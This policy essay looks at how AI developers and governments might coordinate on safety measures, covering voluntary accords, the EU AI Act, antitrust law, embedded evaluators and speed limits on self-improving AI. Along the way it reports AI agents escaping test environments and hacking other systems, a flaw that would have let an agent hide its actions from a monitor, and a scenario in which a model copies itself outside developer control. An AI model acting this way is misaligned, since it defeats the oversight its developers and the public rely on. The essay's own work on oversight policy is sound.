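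There are only about half a dozen leading AI developers, and unlike the students they can talk to each other, so the size of the group doesn't by itself mean they will settle on the lowest effort. Weber's result supports starting with two or three companies, keeping a public record of how well they comply, and then admitting others. But his newcomers couldn't profit by staying out, while a developer outside an agreement can go on racing. The students in both experiments also had no reason to cheat on a group that was doing well. AI companies may have such a reason, which would make their problem harder than the one the large groups failed to solve.

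### A danger with no known threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) ran an experiment on groups that can avoid a shared disaster only if their members contribute enough in total. Each group had ten players, and each player had 20 chips. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each to contribute, and the other ten cost €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every player 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. The players could make proposals and pledges first, but these were not binding.

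Groups that knew the threshold usually reached it. Groups that knew only that it lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely, contributed so little that disaster was almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which ranged from €10 to €20, made little difference.

This happens because an uncertain threshold turns an assurance problem into a prisoner's dilemma. When a group knows it needs 150 chips and has contributed exactly that many, a player who takes back a €1 chip saves 95 cents but loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. With the 5-cent payment, the contributor gets back 20 cents for €1, while the ten players together gain €2.

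The range doesn't have to shrink to a single number. If it covers w chips, one more chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to the player who gives it, which is more than €1 when w is below about 16. In a follow-up experiment published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range and found a fairly sharp dividing line of this kind between success and failure.

Nobody knows how capable an AI has to be before its developer is likely to lose control of it, and expert opinion varies widely. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI developers have the same weakness as the players, because they disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and can't see how others would respond. Better measurement would help. A group could also agree on an arbitrary line, such as a limit on the computing power used in training, but it would work like a known threshold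 only if something bad reliably happened to whoever crossed it. The experimenters ensured this in the laboratory by taking the €15, but AI companies would need somebody to impose a penalty.

The players also all believed in the disaster, since the instructions told them about it. Some AI developers doubt that theirs is possible.

### Standards, accords, laws and treaties

Rivals and governments have four main instruments for getting a group to adopt a protection.

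| Instrument | Whom it covers | Who checks | What a defector risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | Companies that choose to follow it | The companies, their customers or a hired auditor | Lost reputation or customers |
| Voluntary accord | The signatories | Whoever the signatories accept | Public criticism |
| Law | Every company that does business in the territory | A regulator or a court | Fines, or a ban on sales |
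| Treaty | Countries that join, and the companies they control | Other members or international inspectors | Retaliation, or the end of the treaty |

Over time, a standard can become binding even on companies that never signed it, if large customers refuse to buy from those that ignore it or a court treats it as the normal level of care. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that the three companies are planning an industry standards body. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that this would have to happen without the US government leading it.

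### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

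| Layer | Its task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems |
| An internal team | Check that the controls and monitors work, and see that someone fixes any faults |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the same controls independently |
| A committee of independent directors | Receive reports from everyone above, and make sure that the company fixes what they find |

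Any company could set up all four layers without waiting for its rivals, and most of the benefit would come through its own models. The accord's text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely". So the accord coordinates companies in adopting individual protections. It sets no common limit on pace, and a company could satisfy every layer while doubling the speed of its research.

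These layers are still worth having. An internal team assigned to look for gaps might have noticed that OpenAI wasn't using its chain-of-thought monitors on the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Joint signing also makes the expense easier for a manager to defend, because the main American rivals have promised to bear it too.

Signing the accord together gives the companies little assurance about one another. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so a strict audit at one company and a lenient one at another could both qualify. Each company's auditors report to its own board, and a rival that never sees the report can't tell how strict the audit was. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could make the audits more alike.

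The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. A company that dropped its outside auditor would not be fined, but it would be embarrassed and might lose favor with the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or what it could do.

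Those present disagreed about what should come next. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord's text is compatible with both readings, since it says that writing the four layers into law may later make sense.

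### The Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the countries include France and Canada, and the companies include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

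The promise to share alerts goes further than the White House Accord, because an alert is useful only if others receive it. But Google and Meta signed the accord and not the Paris Call, while Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. Neither the US nor China joined the Paris Call. Of the companies named here, only Anthropic and OpenAI made both sets of promises, and both had already published detailed accounts of their own incidents.

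### The EU AI Act

Companies must comply with the EU's AI Act to sell their models in Europe. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026), the highest fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

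The highest fine, 3 percent of turnover, is €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. If the company thinks it has a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the fine deters only violations worth less than €750 million to it. A company that expects a permanent lead over its rivals may value a violation far more highly. Losing access to the European market would cost most developers much more than a fine.

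The Commission's first cases may show how far the law reaches. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over AI agents that escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could regulate finished models but would have little power over the testing stage, when the hacking happened.

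The Act places duties on each company separately and doesn't slow the industry to a common speed, but it helps with coordination by putting the same costs on every competitor in Europe.

US law is less extensive. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues for stronger federal duties, noting that California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and evaluations of their models. In June, Trump created a voluntary scheme in which developers share advanced models with the government. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called the scheme a step in the right direction but told CGTN (2026) that the government also needs the power to block dangerous releases.

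Sacks opposes a US regulator, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the state offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) reports that he expects models to wait in long queues for approval, and that he thinks the US would be at a disadvantage because China won't adopt the same rules. Queues are a real danger if models need permission before release, but a duty to publish test results would not cause them. His point about China is harder to answer. A national law can stop American companies from undercutting each other on safety, but it does not remove the competition between countries and may make it feel more urgent.

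### A hotline and harder bargains

The US and China have taken one small joint step. In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced measures to establish the incident hotline that Amodei welcomed. The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Chinese servers, China might think the US had attacked deliberately. A quick call could clear this up if China believed the explanation.

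Washington and Moscow set up a similar line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. Treaties limiting nuclear weapons came years later.

Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. He considers an agreement to test models before release harder, followed by a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. He ranks a general slowdown or pause as the hardest.

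The ranking makes sense given what each side would give up. Neither government gains much when a terrorist gets help with a virus, so both may comply with a ban on such help without much policing. In a general slowdown, each side would forgo medical and economic benefits as well as military ones, and the US would give up some of its lead. Amodei argues that slowing self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. He compares it to treaties that capped the number of missiles and left both sides with a deterrent. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, thinks a slowdown is possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" given the state of the world.

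### When an agreement breaks competition law

An agreement between rival companies to slow down may be a crime under competition law, an obstacle that governments don't face. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example.

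A joint pause looks very much like one. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. The table combines Felstead's analysis with that of Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*:

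| What the companies do | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They exchange jailbreaks, signs of attacks and defences | Usually low |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Uncertain, since one company's failed test still stops another's product |
| They promise one another to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
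| They pause because a statute requires it | Largely gone |

Felstead points out that firm commitments, duties to notify, inspections and penalties are what make a pause likely to hold, but they are also the best evidence that the companies made an agreement. The law is therefore most tolerant of a pause that each company can abandon whenever it likes.

Good intentions may not protect rivals from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages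 of three times the loss.

That litigation began on September 18, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, when four consumers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a California federal court. They claim that a slowdown could harm people who pay for the companies' products (ABC15, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the proposal and his rivals' supportive replies as the acceptance. It cites no leaked emails or secret meetings.

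Nobody yet knows whether a court will treat public enthusiasm as an agreement, but the suit points to a serious problem with conditional commitments. A company that promises to stop if its rivals stop gives them the assurance they lack, but a hostile lawyer can describe the same promise as an invitation to form a cartel. To avoid that risk, companies may not say what they would do, leaving their rivals to guess.

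### Do the companies need an exemption?

Amodei thinks certain safety conversations between companies would need a narrow waiver from the government. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint cites the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the talks were risky, and the decision to go ahead as a sign of intent.

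Amodei and Altman may disagree less than it seems. Companies that compare jailbreaks or testing methods probably need no waiver, and Altman could be right about most of what the three had been discussing. Amodei's plan also includes limits on the rate of progress, which carry much greater legal risk.

Most officials and experts who have spoken out side with Altman on the exemption, though not always for his reasons. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies.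 In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the request a ruse.

Some of this hostility may come from differing ideas of what the companies want. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies approaching Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

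Antitrust specialists questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly rejected an exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. One suggested a letter in which the Justice Department reviews a specific plan in advance. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the previous administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the authorities had not replaced them by the summer of 2026.

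New guidance could follow the model of the 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity from the Justice Department and the FTC, which reassured companies that they could share technical information about threats. But Mondaq doubts that this model extends to agreements about release dates or the pace of development. Guidance also doesn't bind consumers or state attorneys general, who can sue even when federal officials approve. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds only partial protection in existing statutes, including one that covers joint research.

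A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at a given threshold would avoid these problems, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. It would also cover companies that would never have signed an agreement. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. In November, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI, along with risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

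### Checking a rival's training run

Even a lawful agreement won't last if cheating is easy to hide. Suppose a company gains $1 billion for every month it trains in secret, but loses $4 billion once its rivals find out and resume racing. Cheating is profitable if the rivals take more than four months to find out. Verification therefore has to be quick as well as accurate.

The best evidence of what a company is doing is also what it most wants to keep from its rivals. A full record of a training run would show whether the company had broken a limit, but it would also show rivals how to copy its model. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. From 1996, the US, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a way to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. Their solution was an "information barrier", a device that takes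 detailed measurements inside a closed box and shows the inspector only a red or a green light.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for inspectors to check large AI training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips. Each chip would occasionally save evidence of the weights it was working on. This could be a hash, a short code that is calculated from the weights and changes if they change, but can't be used to reconstruct them. Inspectors would later collect hashes from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which training run had produced them. The inspectors could test the developer's account by repeating small parts of the run on secure computers.

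Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a developer used 5 percent of its chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 60 chips would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If it used only 1 percent, a sample of 60 would include one about 45 percent of the time, and inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips for a 95 percent chance. Sampling can't detect a run on chips that the inspectors don't know about, so Shavit's scheme also requires somebody to track chips from the factory onwards.

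This kind of check works best for a limit on the size of training runs. The pace of progress is harder to measure because developers also improve their algorithms, which they can do through small experiments. Counting chips would not show whether a team was studying safety or looking for a faster way to train. Missile treaties were easier to verify because satellites could photograph the silos.

Amodei calls evaluators embedded inside a company the key step for verifying any promise about the pace of development, since they can follow the training process as well as test the finished model. But an evaluator who understands a company's plans also knows its secrets, and companies have already withheld full access from their evaluators partly for that reason. Automated checks expose fewer secrets but also miss more violations. A serious agreement would probably need both automated checks and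 embedded evaluators. The evaluators would be able to tell rivals whether a company had kept its promise, and would risk a heavy penalty if they told them anything else.

Rivals also have to trust the evaluator. Amodei suggested METR, but Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, writes that industry sceptics point to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Other safety organisations employ former staff of the leading companies or accept free use of their models. Even an honest evaluator can fail to reassure a competitor who doubts its honesty.

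### Who should write the rules?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the companies set the rules at all. He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere and that commercial competition is dangerous. But he thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and he expects the company to revise them if they ever get in its way.

Karpf's most specific argument is about Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors to be there, and that banks cooperate because they fear large fines. Evaluators whom a company invites in can't rely on either a government requirement or the threat of fines. He adds that if evaluators earn far less than the engineers they work alongside, many will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and if the company's backers pay them just as well, they are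 hardly independent. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a related complaint in the Los Angeles Times. He fears that a few powerful companies in one country would decide how fast everyone else may go. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley suspect that a slowdown brokered by the leading companies would preserve their lead. Although Karpf wants a stronger regulator and Sacks wants none, all these critics doubt that the companies would restrain themselves and their rivals fairly.

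Amodei's main reply is that laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that companies should set voluntary standards "in parallel with the regulatory route". He had also asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, which fits poorly with Karpf's description of him as a believer in self-regulation. Voluntary practice can also improve a law, because legislators can see which tests work and what they cost before requiring them of everyone.

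This answers the complaint about timing but not the one about power. Companies that write the first standards have an advantage when a legislature copies them, and they may choose tests they already pass. Karpf's objection is strongest for pacing, where Amodei himself wants the government's help. If a few companies set a speed limit for the industry, they also decide who stays ahead, and a newcomer has no say. By contrast, if a company picks its own sandbox and monitors badly, an outside auditor may notice, and its rivals remain free to do better.

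### Response plans filed in advance

Agreements to prevent a disaster don't settle what each party would do if prevention failed. Suppose an AI model copies itself to computers outside its developer's control. The developer might want to keep its own systems running to track the model, while the company that rents out the computers plans to shut them down. Each plan may be sensible by itself, but together they could destroy the evidence needed to trace the model.

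Mengesha argues that current safety policies neglect this kind of problem. Their if-then commitments concern each company's own decisions. In a crisis, companies and governments would either have their most important conversations for the first time or act without knowing what the others were thinking.

In March 2026, Mengesha proposed a Scenario Response Registry to prevent this. A public authority would publish a set of possible emergencies chosen by an independent, rotating panel. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts in the plans and suggest changes. It could show the plans only to those who need them.

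Other dangerous fields have comparable arrangements. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides a common scale for nuclear incidents, so that officials in different countries don't have to argue during an emergency about what a warning means.

A filed plan is a conditional commitment with a date. In an assurance problem, filing such plans could be enough to change behaviour, because each developer would learn that others intended to act and at what point. Mengesha thinks openness might improve coordination substantially, even without legal force. Filing with a public authority may also be safer under competition law than direct talks between rivals, though a plan to delay a product could still raise legal questions if competitors saw it.

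Companies have reasons to resist precise triggers. A precise trigger limits their freedom later, and vagueness helps them bargain with regulators and competitors. A badly chosen trigger could also set off false alarms and make people less willing to respond to the next warning. Mengesha therefore suggests rewards for good plans, such as access to public computing power or government contracts, and bonds that a company would lose if it failed to act when its trigger was met. The size of the bond would matter, because a $50 million bond would not persuade a developer to take a model offline if doing so would lose it $500 million.

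## How should an oversight measure be put in place: alone, by common rule, or both?

An AI company that wants better oversight of its models can install a measure itself, ask for a rule that binds every company, or do both. Six questions help it choose:

| Question | Answer that favours acting alone | Answer that favours a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does the measure work for a lone adopter? | Yes, on its own systems | Only if others adopt it too |
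| Who is hurt if it fails? | Mostly the adopter | Mostly outsiders |
| Does the adopter lose ground to rivals? | Little or none | So much that it may drop the measure |
| Can users or attackers switch provider? | No, or they gain nothing by it | Yes, easily |
| Does it need a common format? | No | Yes, because others have to read it |
| Can outsiders check it? | Nobody else relies on it | Others rely on it and can check it |

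The answers point to one of four routes:

| What the answers show | Route |
|---|---|
| It works alone, mainly protects the adopter and costs little ground | Adopt it now |
| It works alone, but outsiders bear much of the harm, or rivals and attackers gain from its absence elsewhere | Adopt it now and also require it of everyone |
| It is useful only if others can read or compare the results | Agree a standard |
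| It does little alone, or costs a lone adopter too much | Make a conditional commitment, with verification |

Rivals have no reason to rely on a promise they can't check. If there is no way to check yet, companies need to build one before they exchange promises. If a rival would cheat even when everyone else complied, stopping it will take a rule with penalties.

Parts of a measure may belong on different routes, as some of these examples show:

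| | Human approval of an agent's actions | Incident reporting | Embedded evaluators | Speed limit on AI that improves AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone? | Yes | Partly | Yes | Very little |
| Who is hurt? | The deployer, and people its decisions affect | Other companies and the public | The company and the public | Potentially everyone |
| Loses ground? | A little | Some, through lawsuits and bad publicity | A little, if secrets leak | A lot |
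| Can people switch? | Impatient customers can | Customers can move to a company that hides its incidents | Hardly matters | Customers and researchers can move to a faster company |
| Common format? | No | Yes | Helpful for comparison | Yes, a shared definition |
| Checkable? | Partly | Poorly, without inside access | Yes, if evaluators can publish | Only with inside access |
| Route | Adopt now, and require it where outsiders bear the harm | Adopt now, agree a standard, and require reports of serious incidents | Adopt now and require it of all | Conditional commitment with verification, then a law |

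### Human approval and Article 14

A deployer that has an employee approve an agent's payments protects itself whatever other deployers do, provided the employee has time to think. An employee who gets 400 approval requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, but would have 24 minutes for each if only the 20 largest payments needed approval.

An overseer needs more than time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that an overseer must understand the system well enough to recognise a problem and have the power to act on it. Overseers can also make matters worse by overruling a system that was right.

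Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, a radiologist might correct a single faulty report, a system designer might notice over many scans that the model has become less accurate, and a compliance officer might order retraining. The hospital can set up all three without consulting other hospitals.

Some systems act too quickly for anyone to approve each step. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injector pumps, where engineers build the limits into the machine. This works because engineers know exactly what the pump can do and under what conditions it will run. They know far less about what a general-purpose agent might try, so a deployer has to restrict the agent's access as well as its speed.

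Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Most agents that book flights or write code fall outside the high-risk category, so their deployers must decide for themselves which actions need approval.

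The case for a law is strong in hiring because a wrong rejection harms the applicant, while the employer pays for the checking. The law doesn't need to prescribe a common format, since one employer's approvals are useful even if nobody else can read them.

An inspector can easily confirm that a company has appointed an overseer, but it is harder to confirm that the overseer exercises judgment. One way to test this is to plant known errors in the work the overseer reviews. An overseer who approves 15 of 20 planted errors is not providing meaningful oversight, even if the paperwork is in order.

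### Incident reporting

A company that studies its own agents' near misses can fix its systems without telling anyone. Publishing the near misses mostly helps other companies, and only if someone there acts on the reports.

Companies that hesitate to report incidents because they fear lawsuits have some reason for doing so. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

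Companies can start publishing incident reports now and adopt a common format when one is ready. A legal duty to report serious incidents would stop companies from gaining an advantage by staying silent, but only if someone could detect missing reports. An evaluator with access to a company's records could estimate how many are missing. If the evaluator found 20 reportable incidents in a random sample of the records and the company had reported 12 of them, the company would probably be reporting about 60 percent overall.

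### The access that evaluators have received

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's. Amodei wanted the evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. Both companies have begun, on different terms:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15 | November 16 |
| Evaluators | METR, with narrower roles for SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
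| Access | Six METR employees see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Each evaluator sees the models, data and records that its assignment needs |
| Main exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and free conversation with staff whom OpenAI hasn't approved |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions | Evaluators can publish after OpenAI removes confidential information |

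CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. It also reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of one chapter of a risk report.

OpenAI's arrangement is more like a set of separate research projects. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments,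 which was a main purpose of having evaluators.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects especially to the limits on talking to staff, because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The projects look useful, but they give evaluators much less access than employees have.

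### What evaluators can and cannot confirm

A company benefits from giving outside evaluators inside access even if its rivals have no evaluators. Between July 21 and August 11, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found a flaw that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.

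Evaluators can also correct what a company tells the public. METR spent 11 weeks that autumn studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving, in a separate review that began before the embedded programme. It concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

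This finding matters for Anthropic's promises to delay, because two of them depend partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had apparently crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders who saw only Anthropic's public models could have argued that the pace had barely changed.

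But the public can't fully check METR's work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than they should. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious in a race, but it also gives a company a respectable excuse to hide almost anything about its research.

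Evaluators can confirm that a company ran a test, followed a procedure or delayed a training run on the systems they can see. They can't rule out work on systems they don't know about, or yet certify that a model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish their evidence, so that rival companies can copy what works and other scientists can judge the evaluators.

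Money and access may also influence what evaluators report. Anthropic pays Accenture, although it says pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two companies already had a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has opposed such ties in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR takes no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access and free use of their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four companies, acknowledges that the need for good relationships affected METR's judgment calls. METR let companies withdraw without public notice and sometimes held back unflattering claims.

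### Evaluators and joint promises

A company can admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and the same evaluators can later tell those rivals whether the company is keeping a joint promise. Suppose a rival will delay a training run only if it is at least 75 percent sure that Anthropic is delaying too, and it is currently 50 percent sure. Anthropic's evaluators have a 95 percent chance of confirming a delay if Anthropic is delaying, and a 20 percent chance of wrongly confirming one if it is cheating. Their confirmation would raise the rival's confidence to about 83 percent, so the rival would delay.

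If the evaluators had narrower access and missed half of all cheating, their confirmation would raise the rival's confidence to only about 66 percent, which is too low. Whether an agreement works could therefore depend on allowing evaluators to read messages, talk to staff and publish their findings.

It also helps to admit evaluators early. An evaluator who has watched a company for a year knows how fast it usually works and which computers it uses, and will notice a faked slowdown sooner than an inspector who arrives on the day the agreement begins.

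The main weakness of the voluntary programmes is that each company writes the terms for its own evaluators. A law could correct this by setting a minimum level of access, protecting the right to publish unfavourable findings and paying evaluators from a common fund. Companies don't need to wait for that law, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes are already showing which terms cause trouble.

### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

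If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, each generation may arrive before people can examine the last one. Amodei therefore proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems largely without people. Under his proposal, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, giving its staff time to look for dangerous behaviour.

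A company that waits alone gets some protection against a faulty model of its own corrupting its successor. But its rivals' models can still become uncontrollable, and the company falls behind. Suppose a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one did. During a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so it loses 20 days to a rival that doesn't wait. On the same assumption, Anthropic loses about 5 days through its voluntary 14-day wait.

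If the new model tripled the speed of research, the 60-day wait would delay research by 40 days. The temptation to cheat would therefore grow as AI became better at research, which is when the limit would matter most.

The companies would also need to agree on what they are limiting. A cap on computing power would be comparatively easy to check, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, although it considers that figure very uncertain. Such a cap might slow progress overall, but it would not address this cause.

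A limit on the rate of progress would be very hard to enforce. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That range includes 2, so if the law forbade more than a doubling, even evaluators with months of inside access couldn't tell whether Anthropic had broken it. Staff impressions are even less reliable. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence.

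A waiting period is easier to check because evaluators can look in a company's records for the first day researchers used a new model. They would still have to decide which uses count.

A company can try a short wait on its own to learn what it loses by waiting and how to record the wait. A longer wait needs either a conditional commitment that evaluators can verify or, preferably, a law, because a mutual promise between rivals could violate competition law. The limit would eventually have to cover foreign developers too, or the dangerous work would move abroad.

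### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to wait for agreement on a measure that a company could install today. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. A hospital doesn't need those standards to let a radiologist overrule a faulty AI scan report. Anthropic gave METR access before anyone had agreed on standards for evaluators.

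Suppose that restricting an agent's access to files would prevent one damaging mistake a year at each of 1,000 companies, and that a standard will take two years to write. If every company waits for the standard, 2,000 preventable mistakes will happen in the meantime. If 100 companies start immediately, they will prevent 200 of those mistakes, whatever the other 900 do.

The opposite mistake is to rely on separate safeguards where only a shared rule will work. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had filters, monitors, published risk reports and outside evaluators, and its chief executive was calling for slower progress. Its models were still improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The safeguards may well have made each model safer, but they did not limit the pace of development, and a second company with equally good safeguards would only have kept the race going.

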